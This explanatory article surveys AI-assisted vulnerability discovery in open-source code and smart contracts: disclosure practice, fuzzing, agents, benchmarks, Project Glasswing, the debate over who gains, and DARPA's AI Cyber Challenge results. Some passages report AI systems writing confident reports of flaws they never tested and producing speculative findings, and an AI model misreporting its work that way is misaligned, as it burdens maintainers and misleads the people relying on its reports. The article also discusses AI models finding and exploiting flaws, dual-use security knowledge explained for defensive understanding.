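# AI-assisted vulnerability discovery in smart contracts and critical open-source code

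## How software flaws are found, reported and exploited

AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is the use of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search software for security flaws. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, let someone do what the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another customer's files or withdrawing someone else's money. People have hunted for them for decades, some to get them repaired and some to exploit them. Around 2023 researchers began using language models for parts of the search, and much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from open-source software and smart contracts. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and build into a product. Volunteers maintain much of it, and commercial products depend on it heavily. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by fixed rules.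 It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

Most programming errors, or bugs, are not vulnerabilities. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* limits the term to errors that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Such an error lets someone read or change what they should not, or cut other people off from a service. Even sensible advice on making a program sturdier does not count.

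### One flaw, from suspicion to installed update

In an invented example, two volunteers maintain a small open-source library that opens image files. The library is built into a photo app, a web browser and a television maker's products. A security researcher reading the code notices that the library trusts a size written inside the image file without checking it against the actual content. She suspects that a malformed image could make the library read memory that holds other data, perhaps a password. When a suspicion like this comes from a model and nobody has checked it, it is called a candidate finding.

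She makes such an image and opens it in a test program on her own computer, and the program crashes as she predicted. The image is a proof of concept, a test showing that someone can trigger the flaw. An exploit goes further. It is a working attack that uses a vulnerability to cause harm, such as running code or taking funds. The work needed to get from a proof of concept to an exploit varies a lot. Operating systems contain defences that reduce many attempted exploits to crashes, and getting past them can take longer than finding the flaw. A candidate finding that turns out not to be a vulnerability is a false positive. Hers would have been one if another part of the library had rejected impossible sizes first.

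A flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers, the people responsible for the project, don't know about it. They have no reason to look for it until someone reports it, and an attacker may have found it a year earlier and kept quiet.

A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* explains that details published too soon can serve attackers as a blueprint. Reporting privately and publishing only after a repair or a deadline is called coordinated disclosure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre for such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

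The maintainers now triage the report: they check it, judge its severity and decide what to do about it. OpenSSF advises them to acknowledge it within a day or two and then decide whether it describes intended behaviour, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a real vulnerability. Only a real vulnerability goes further. For the image library, the maintainers open the researcher's file, see the crash and agree with her on an embargo, a period in which everyone involved keeps the flaw secret, commonly for 45 to 90 days at most. The longer the embargo lasts, the more time an attacker has to find the flaw independently while users know nothing about it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies also warn, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), that an embargo with many participants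 is more likely to leak. The maintainers write and test the repair in private too, because an attacker watching the project could recognise a security patch in public testing and exploit the flaw before the patch is released.

While preparing the patch, the maintainers request a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999. The record gives a known vulnerability a public identifier and description. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish the records, ideally when the flaw becomes public. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, these organisations can reserve an identifier before the details are ready and can reject an unsuitable one, and a vendor can later dispute a record's validity. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds a severity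 score, the type of weakness and the affected versions, but only for flaws within its scope, such as those in software that the federal government uses. A count of CVE records is therefore a loose measure of danger, because it includes both serious flaws and reports that vendors dispute.

On release day the maintainers publish the new version and an advisory explaining what it fixes. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the vendor's fix came before its announcement in about 78% of cases, by a mean of nearly 17 days. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, and OpenSSF estimates that withholding the details gives users a few extra days at most. Some vendors fix a flaw without mentioning it. CISA and its partners advise against these silent fixes, partly because users are far less likely to install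 an update if nobody has told them it matters.

The television maker is still using the old library. Its engineers must notice the new version, build it into their own software, test it and ship it, and then the owner must accept the update. Willis (2025), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, calls the delay between the original repair and its adoption by such dependent products the "upstream patch gap". The television remains vulnerable until the update is installed, and throughout that time attackers have access to a public description of the flaw.

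*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks came on average a week before the patch. In 2018 the mean was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and a few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero, so the negative figure does not show that attackers exploit most flaws before a patch is available. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports data from the telecoms company Verizon on more than 13,000 organisations, whose median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. In 2025 these organisations fully patched only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers were known to use.

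### Older ways of finding flaws

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists manual code review, static analysis and dynamic testing as the traditional approaches to finding flaws. The researcher in the image library example used manual review. A reviewer works out what the code should do, then looks for places where it does something else or relies on an assumption that an attacker could make untrue. People are good at finding flaws that depend on the purpose of the code. A program that lets any employee approve their own expenses may run without errors, and only someone who knows what approval is for will see the problem. But large projects run to millions of lines, few people can review them well, and reviewers become less attentive as they tire.

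Static analysis is the automatic inspection of code without running it. An analyser traces how data could move through a program and raises an alarm wherever a dangerous pattern seems possible, for instance where the program divides by a number from outside without checking that it isn't zero. To avoid missing errors, the analyser treats as possible many paths that the program can never take, and each of these can produce a false alarm. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, examined 433 alarms from an analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers had found 105 to be real. Each alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to check, so the 328 false ones took about 55 to 109 hours in total. The alarms covered three common types of bug, and not all of the bugs mattered for security. Static analysers also miss many real bugs, according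 to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), and false alarms are a main reason developers ignore the tools or stop using them.

Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program and feeds it huge numbers of random or mutated inputs until something breaks. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further, and extra checks inside the program catch memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. A fuzzer aimed at the image library might well produce the researcher's malformed file by chance. Fuzzing's great advantage is that each crash comes with the input that caused it, so maintainers can reproduce the problem. Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a service that fuzzes open-source projects continuously, had helped to find and repair over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Somebody first has to write a fuzzing target, a small program that passes the random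 input to the right part of the code, and as Kilian and Ingram of Google point out in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), maintainers then have to look after it. Code that no target reaches stays untested. Fuzzers also do poorly on flaws that cause no crash, and would miss the one that allows self-approved expenses.

### How smart contracts differ

On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, developers write a contract in a programming language, translate it into bytecode (instructions for the network's shared virtual machine) and place it at a fixed address. Anyone can then send a transaction that calls one of its functions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes exchanges and lending markets built from such contracts that together hold billions of dollars. The network carries out any withdrawal the code permits, and no person reviews it first.

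Smart contracts' balances and bytecode are public. Their source code usually is too, but not always. In a sample of 39,000 traded tokens that Xiao, Killian and colleagues examined in a project for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 23,500 had verified source code on the blockchain's public explorer. An attacker can therefore read a contract's rules, see how much money it holds and rehearse a theft on a private copy of the blockchain, where the same starting state and transactions always give the same result. Defenders can rehearse attacks in the same way, and researchers can measure an attack in dollars without touching anyone's money.

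A theft on a blockchain settles at once, and normally no one can reverse it. With ordinary software, a bank may reverse a payment or an administrator may restore a backup. Xiao and colleagues report that in November 2025 an attacker exploited an error in how the trading application Balancer rounded numbers to steal more than $120 million from other users.

Repair is also harder, because deployed contract code is fixed by default. Many projects get round this by having a permanent contract pass calls to a second one that the developers can replace, and some include a switch that pauses withdrawals. Either feature gives whoever holds the keys power over users' money, which many users came to a blockchain to avoid. Where an upgrade is possible, it protects every user immediately, unlike a fix to the image library, which doesn't protect a television until that television is updated. Where it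 is not possible, the developers can only urge users to withdraw, and attackers learn from the warning where to look. Developers are also often anonymous, so a researcher who finds a flaw may have nobody to report it to.

Projects therefore do much of their security work before deployment. In an audit, a security firm is paid to review the code and list its findings. In an audit contest, run on platforms such as Code4rena, independent auditors compete to find vulnerabilities within a fixed period and share a pool of prize money. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports, and it usually continues after deployment. Ordinary software companies and some open-source projects also offer bounties, but someone who finds a flaw in a smart contract could take the funds instead of reporting it. Peng and colleagues note that costly exploits remain common despite these measures.

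### What an agent adds

A language model by itself receives text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, for example to read files or run tests. In the loop Nie and colleagues describe, the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, carries it out and reasons over the result before choosing the next. The software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory is called a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are examples. The same model can perform better in one scaffold than in another, so a test result measures the model and scaffold together.

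An agent given the image library might read the code that handles file sizes, suspect that a check is missing, build a test file and run the program on it. If the program rejects the file, the agent can drop the idea or revise it. If the program crashes, the agent writes a report and attaches the test file. The agent starts by reading the code to understand its purpose, as a human reviewer does, and can then check its suspicion by running the program, as in fuzzing. Agents can also use the older tools, for example by sorting a static analyser's alarms or writing fuzzing targets.

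An AI model can write a fluent report about a flaw that it never tested. It can also run a test that only partly supports its report, such as one that crashes a function no outsider can reach. Somebody therefore still has to triage the result. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding before the company sends it out, and the company labels it as AI-found.

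### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe how good a search is. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the search finds. Suppose the image library contains 10 vulnerabilities. An agent reports 20 candidate findings, and checking shows that 8 are real and 12 are false positives. Its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A more cautious agent reports 4 findings, all real, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%.

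Which agent is better depends on who uses its reports. The two volunteers have to read every report, and they waste 12 investigations on the first agent's. A company about to launch a smart contract may gladly accept those wasted investigations if the agent also finds four more real flaws. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can discard the other findings without telling anybody.

Precision and recall are rarely measured in the same experiment. Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so a live search can measure precision but not true recall. Of the Tencent analyser's 433 alarms, 105 were real bugs, a precision of 24%, but the alarms alone cannot show how many bugs it missed. To measure recall, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of programs with known flaws. Peng and colleagues point out that current smart-contract benchmarks, including their own, measure only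 recall and do not penalise false positives, so an agent could score well by reporting nearly everything.

If a flaw was public before a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains nothing, the model may have seen the answer during training. The presence of a test's answers in the training data is called contamination, and it makes a model that remembers a flaw appear to have found it. Evaluators usually avoid this by testing only on flaws that became public after the cutoff.

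### Dates to the end of 2025

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016, and for some years fuzzing was the main form of automation in open-source security. In August 2023 Google announced that language models could write fuzzing targets. The same month DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

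In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, complained publicly about bug bounty reports that people had produced with language models. The reports were long, polite and well organised, but the flaws in them did not exist. Other open-source maintainers described similar reports over the following two years.

In June 2024 Project Zero described Naptime, a scaffold that gave a language model the tools of a human vulnerability researcher. Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. That November, Big Sleep announced its first real flaw, in the database engine SQLite. Later that month Google said AI-written fuzzing targets had found 26 flaws, SC Media reported. By July 2025 Big Sleep had its own public issue tracker, and Willis included it in a trial under which Google would announce within about a week that it had reported a flaw,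 without giving technical details. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its challenge, in which seven teams' systems worked on real open-source code where the organisers had planted flaws. That October Xiao and colleagues ran agents in simulation against 2,849 recently deployed smart contracts with no known vulnerabilities, and the agents found new vulnerabilities.

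## Four views of what AI bug-finding does to security

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding vulnerabilities to release to the public straight away. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source projects early access so that they could search their own software first. Much of the public argument about AI bug-finding since then has been about this programme.

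Some people expect AI bug-finding to help defenders more than attackers, and others expect the opposite. A third view is that the outcome depends mostly on how many people are available to check and repair flaws, and a fourth is that the AI companies have not backed up their claims. Many people hold more than one of these views, and Anthropic has argued for parts of the first three.

### Defenders gain

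The fullest case is in *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026 by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla concedes that security has so far favoured attackers. Browser makers lacked the tools to thoroughly examine every place a flaw could be, and an attacker needs only one flaw. They therefore gave up on eliminating exploits and tried to make each one so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford it, and even they would think twice before wasting it on a casual target.

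Mozilla traces the attacker's edge to flaws that people can find and machines can't. Skilled people reading the source find flaws that fuzzing misses, but such people are scarce. An attacker could set them to work for months on a single flaw, while Mozilla had to spread its own over the whole browser. If a model can cheaply find whatever those people can find, the attacker's months of patience buy very little. The argument needs four premises:

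1. Owners can search their software with the strongest models at least as early as attackers can.
2. The models find every kind of flaw that the best human researchers find, so attackers have no private stock to draw on.
3. The number of flaws is finite, and repairs remove them faster than new code adds them.
4. Owners repair what they find, and users install the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws.

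If all four claims hold, attackers will have fewer and fewer flaws to exploit. Mozilla supports the claim about the models with its own experience. Its engineers had not come across any type of flaw that humans can find but Mythos Preview could not, or any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. The second observation matters because some commentators expect future models to discover kinds of vulnerability that people don't yet understand. Each new model would then expose flaws in code that had seemed secure. Mozilla doubts that this will happen, because people designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. In a footnote, Mozilla acknowledges that if AI writes more of the code, people may no longer be able to understand programs, and flaws may become more complicated as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

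Anthropic puts more weight on who gets to search first. When it launched Glasswing, it argued that the skills that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable for fixing software and writing new software with fewer flaws. It hoped to give defenders a "durable advantage", and later, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a "permanent advantage". Anthropic expects many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, so it wants defenders to use their head start quickly.

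OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) takes a more guarded view of AI bug-finding in smart contracts. The benchmark measures how well agents detect, repair and exploit flaws in contracts. OpenAI expects agents to transform the work of both attackers and defenders, and urges developers to use AI auditing routinely. It sees its own job as speeding up defenders and slowing misuse through safety training, automated monitoring, and vetting people who get the most advanced abilities. Google was searching open-source code with OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep well before Glasswing. It joined that programme as a launch partner, along with Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Introduces Project Glasswing to Identify and Eliminate Security Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

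Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime security writer, agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

### Attackers gain, at least for some years

In late May 2026 Manuel Aráoz told the public to treat all of decentralised finance, or DeFi, as unsafe. DeFi consists of lending, trading and saving services that run on smart contracts. Aráoz is a co-founder and former chief technology officer of OpenZeppelin, which audits such contracts. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* describes him as one of the earliest figures in the field. He had been advising friends and family to withdraw their money, even from Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, which many users consider low-risk. BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Security Expert Warns All DeFi Unsafe as AI Agents Outpace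 Auditors* notes that OpenZeppelin had helped to secure all three.

His reason fits in a sentence, which Bankless' *Is DeFi's Security Model Broken?* reproduces: "defenders need to fix every bug while attackers need just one exploit". Mozilla describes the same asymmetry. Mozilla thinks that cheap, thorough search can remove it, whereas Aráoz thinks that better search makes it worse, because the attacker is searching too. Spelled out, and with the points that others have added, his case runs:

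1. A defender who repairs all the flaws but one can still lose everything.
2. Agents are better than people at finding flaws, and attackers can use agents.
3. A search costs little next to the funds at risk, so an attacker can afford many searches that turn up nothing.
4. Much deployed code stays vulnerable after someone has found the flaw, either because its developers can't change it or because its users are slow to update.

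Fortune's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026) predicts that AI will cut the time for an attack from weeks to hours, which would make exploits faster, cheaper and more frequent. The risk it describes extends beyond DeFi to open-source code, where an attack on one widely used component can reach every product built on it and is very hard to detect.

An audit before launch covers only what the auditors could find at the time, and the contract may then remain unchanged for years while the tools for attacking it improve. CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* reports that one-time audits may be too slow a defence against attackers with AI, and that projects are adding live monitoring and circuit breakers, which halt a contract when its activity looks abnormal.

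The qualification "at least for some years" comes largely from people who expect defenders to win in the end. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic warns of an interim period in which people find vulnerabilities quickly but patch them slowly. Models of this class reduce the time and money needed to exploit flaws as well as find them, so any delay before a flaw is patched becomes more dangerous. Anthropic does not estimate how long this period will last.

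OpenZeppelin distanced itself from Aráoz, its co-founder, after his warning. The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe* summarises the firm's position as "real but manageable". Marc Zeller, a prominent figure in Aave's governance, was among the critics who, either to BeInCrypto or in public, blamed the recent losses on failures of operational security, such as who holds the keys and how well they guard them. An attacker who steals a key doesn't need a flaw in the code. If Zeller is right, agents that find such flaws would have had little to do with those losses, and more thorough audits of the contracts would not have prevented them.

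### Human capacity is the limit

curl, the data transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg leads, runs in an estimated thirty billion installations, and a handful of people look after its security. Besides triage, a patch and an advisory, each confirmed flaw obliges them to work out when it entered the code and to correspond with the researcher throughout, as Stenberg explains in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). By May 2026 more than one report was arriving every day. Stenberg was already working over 50 hours a week, and his wife had for the first time told him she was worried about his hours.

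His case, which several other open-source figures share, starts from the labour that follows a discovery:

1. A reported flaw makes nobody safer until people have checked it, repaired it and released the repair.
2. More computing power produces more reports, but it doesn't produce more maintainers.
3. Maintainers can't ignore the reports, because some of them describe real vulnerabilities.
4. Once maintainers are at their limit, further reports only lengthen the queue and exhaust the people working through it.

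Readers have told Stenberg to ignore anything that AI had a part in. He answers in a series of posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that a real flaw is just as dangerous to users whoever or whatever found it. He cannot quietly drop the minor ones either, because the CVE programme has an appeals process, and if curl refuses an identifier to a true vulnerability, someone else will assign it. He can, however, set a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many of the newer reports depend on bizarre combinations of options that no real application is likely to use, and he thinks issuing CVE records for them creates work for the whole world without protecting anyone.

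The curl project has tried more drastic measures. It accepted no vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recalls that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing features and improving the documentation. He called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since late October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws and says he sees no way to avoid it.

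Larger projects report the same problem. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes him and Quincy Castro of the software security firm Chainguard, who had heard from banks that their AI models were finding vulnerabilities the banks were "not equipped to fix". Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that triage had always been among the hardest parts of the work and that AI scanners had made it worse. He said the tools tend to give users what they ask for, so a person who asks for flaws may get pages of speculation that somebody must then check.

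*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) presents the view of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. It describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out repairs before anyone contacted a maintainer, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). A maintainer of one of the six projects, the networking library Netty, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repair depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

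People who agree that maintainers' capacity is the bottleneck disagree about how to relieve it. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. GitHub's pilot moved the checking to a company's own staff. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduces OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to projects that have asked for them, because Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up. Maintainers' capacity would also increase if models became good enough to write the repairs. In Stenberg's experience with OSS Scanner, a few of the proposed patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix.

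### The claims outrun the evidence

Bruce Schneier, who also belongs in this group, complained in June 2026 that journalists had repeated Anthropic's statements about Mythos so uncritically that most people now believed it was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which he called "just not true". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was glad that the project was finding flaws, some of them dangerous, but found it odd that almost none had been patched. He objected most to Anthropic's withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

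Other critics have gone after the benchmarks or the counting of results, and their complaints add up to this:

1. A high benchmark score may reflect contamination, or a good scaffold rather than a good model.
2. The companies that sell the models decide which successes to announce and how to count them.
3. A count of candidate findings doesn't show how much harm anyone has prevented. For that one needs confirmed flaws, repairs, and some sign that attackers would have used them.
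4. By these stricter measures, the results that outsiders can check fall well short of the announcements.

The conclusion is about what the companies have shown so far, so someone can accept it and still expect the models to become as powerful as advertised.

The complaint about benchmarks comes mainly from BlockSec, a blockchain security firm. Its co-founder Yajin Zhou and his colleagues retested agents on attacks too recent to be in any model's training data, and ran models in scaffolds that other companies had built. No agent completed an exploit. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) takes its title from Zhou's verdict on AI auditing. He still sees a use for agents, arguing that they can scan widely and systematically while people supply knowledge of how a particular protocol works and imagine what an adversary would do with it. OpenAI had itself warned that EVMbench does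 not capture the full difficulty of real contracts, because the most heavily used ones get more scrutiny than those in the benchmark.

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed Glasswing's public record since the month it began. His latest instalment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), compares how many findings Anthropic has announced, how many it has published, how many maintainers have fixed, and how many attackers have exploited. The numbers drop steeply at each stage. Garrity agrees that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities, but he thinks the credit belongs to many models and tools. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes him telling readers that the evidence "still doesn't match the launch narrative".

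Anthropic responds to the charge of secrecy by saying that coordinated disclosure makes the public record lag behind what the models can do, and it promises more detail once patches are widely deployed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticisms against Anthropic's own figures and accepted only some of the criticisms. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair flaws in their own products that never appear in Anthropic's public ledger, so outsiders can't confirm those repairs or count them in Anthropic's favour.

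### Which views fit together

AI bug-finding can benefit defenders even if human capacity limits progress, as long as that capacity can grow. Anthropic believes both that defenders gain and that human capacity is the limit. It wrote in May that progress used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Schneier's two posts are also consistent, because a technology can favour defenders who patch quickly even if one company has exaggerated what its model adds.

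Mozilla and Aráoz may both be right about the software they know best. Mozilla can fix Firefox and send users the update, whereas many smart contracts are hard or impossible to change. Open-source libraries fall in between, because their maintainers can fix them but users get the fix only after other developers include it in their products.

Other combinations of these views are harder to hold. Aráoz calls agents "superhuman", but BlockSec saw them fail at every recent attack it gave them. The two statements are about two months apart and concern different skills, since finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Still, someone who accepts BlockSec's result as a guide to what attackers can do has less reason to leave DeFi.

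Mozilla and Stenberg also disagree about whether the flaws will ever run out. Mozilla writes that "the defects are finite". Stenberg sees an "almost infinite number of combinations" in which a program could use curl's options, and expects AI tools to keep trying them and reporting every small discrepancy. He doesn't reject Mozilla's premise altogether, because he has also noticed that new bugs in curl get harder to find as the easy ones disappear. The disagreement is partly about what separates a vulnerability from a harmless oddity. Under a strict definition of a vulnerability, the number remaining could shrink even as reports kept arriving.

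### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to its models, and its post reporting Glasswing's first results also promoted Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses. OpenAI built EVMbench with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, took some of its tests from the audit of Tempo, a payments blockchain, and was trying out its own security agent, Aardvark. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models. Microsoft owns GitHub, and 商傳媒 reports that Microsoft announced a new security model, MAI Cyber 2, alongside the GitHub pilot. Mozilla's interest is less direct. It had early use of Anthropic's model, and a reputation for safety helps Firefox.

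The critics also have interests. BlockSec sells audits and benefits if projects continue to need human auditors. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) appears on the site of a company that sells intelligence about which vulnerabilities attackers are likely to use, and that intelligence is worth more if most findings turn out not to matter. OpenZeppelin has an obvious reason to call the threat to DeFi manageable, and the warning from Aráoz, its co-founder, was awkward for the firm. Schneier has the least visible stake of those named.

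Stenberg sells support contracts for curl and says so openly. He kept serving paying customers during the July break, which might have persuaded worried companies to sign up, but he reports that none did. The Open Source Security Foundation speaks for maintainers, but Anthropic has a partnership with its Alpha-Omega project, which is to help maintainers with triage.

### Who has changed their mind

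Stenberg's change is the best known. He complained in early 2024 about reports of flaws that did not exist, and in January 2026 he ended curl's paid bug bounty because of them. By that autumn he was writing that "the slop is gone" and that the reports were typically accurate, though far too long. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Poireault that people like Stenberg had turned "180 degrees". That is true of Stenberg's opinion of AI tools in general. In May he had found them clearly better than any older code analyser, but described the excitement about Mythos as "primarily marketing". An Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner later found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, but a subsequent batch of findings from the same service was so trivial that Stenberg may withdraw from it.

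Robinson's complaint changed during 2026. In March he told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that many of the people submitting reports didn't know enough to answer maintainers' questions about them. By September he was saying that the findings were relevant but there were too many of them. He dates the shift to that spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to their strongest security models.

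*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla's engineers, who also remember AI reports as "unwanted slop" only a few months earlier. Their view has changed more than Stenberg's. They used to regard zero exploits as unrealistic, and now they think they can find every flaw. Aráoz moved in the opposite direction, from helping to secure DeFi to telling people to leave it. Garrity's view has hardly changed. He asked in April whether Glasswing was overhyped, and in November he still thought it was.

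### The factual questions that divide them

1. Have agents found serious vulnerabilities in heavily reviewed open-source software, or mostly minor ones? Mozilla reports the former, and much of Stenberg's experience with curl points to the latter.
2. How many of the flaws in a smart contract can an agent find when it can't have seen the answers? BlockSec and OpenAI read the benchmark results differently.
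3. What share of the reported flaws is false, and who does the checking? Anthropic and VulnCheck disagree about the first part, and maintainers care a good deal about the second.
4. Does an attacker who searches smart contracts with agents earn more than the search costs? The case for leaving DeFi is much weaker if the answer is no.
5. Can agents that find flaws also build working exploits, and are attackers using them? Some flaws that an owner can find and repair may still be too hard for an attacker to exploit.
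6. Do maintainers write repairs, and do users install them, as fast as agents find flaws? Schneier's agreement with Mozilla depends on this, and Stenberg and Robinson doubt that maintainers can keep up.
7. Does keeping a flaw secret still protect users when many people with similar tools can find it independently? The duplicates on Torvalds's list suggest that this happens often, and curl has already given up secrecy for its less severe flaws.
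8. Does restricting the strongest models give defenders a useful head start? Anthropic built Glasswing on the assumption that it does. Schneier and Stenberg doubt that Mythos finds much that other models would miss.

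## Real flaws found in open-source software

By late 2026 maintainers had accepted serious AI-found flaws in some of the most heavily reviewed open-source software, including OpenSSL, Firefox, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. The totals that companies announce are much larger because they include findings that maintainers have yet to judge. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629. Maintainers' acceptance, usually in the form of a repair or an advisory, is the best public test of whether a finding is real. This test misses real flaws that maintainers haven't got to yet and includes flaws they repaired as a precaution, without knowing whether anyone could exploit them.

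### The AI Cyber Challenge and Big Sleep

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched for flaws for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, including curl, the Linux component systemd and the network analyser Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities without copying them, so that the answers would not be in any model's training data. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A system scored for a discovery only if it supplied an input that made the program misbehave, and a patch scored up to three times as much.

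The seven systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, so older accounts give the final's results as 77% and 61%. Because the 86% combines the findings of all seven systems, a project that ran only one of them should expect a lower rate.

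DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task: a proof of concept, a patch, an assessment of another tool's alert, or a bundle linking these. The seven teams spent about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws, which includes the cost of the patches and of several teams finding the same flaw.

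Many of the planted flaws could be found without a language model. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same code, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The researchers gave the fuzzer an advantage by aiming it only at parts of each program from which it could reach a planted flaw. The competing systems still found at least 20 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

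The systems also missed flaws they should have caught, often because they had broken down. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system reliably applying basic techniques would have finished in the top three. The final was therefore partly a test of engineering, and its scores are a poor guide to which team used language models best.

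The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C. Maintainers had independently found and repaired one of the C flaws. The teams wrote 11 patches for unplanted flaws, all in Java. DARPA was still reporting the flaws to maintainers when it published these figures, so maintainers may not have accepted all 18.

DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for searching real projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. DARPA paid $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. AI proved particularly useful for finding logic bugs, which older tools don't flag as defects.

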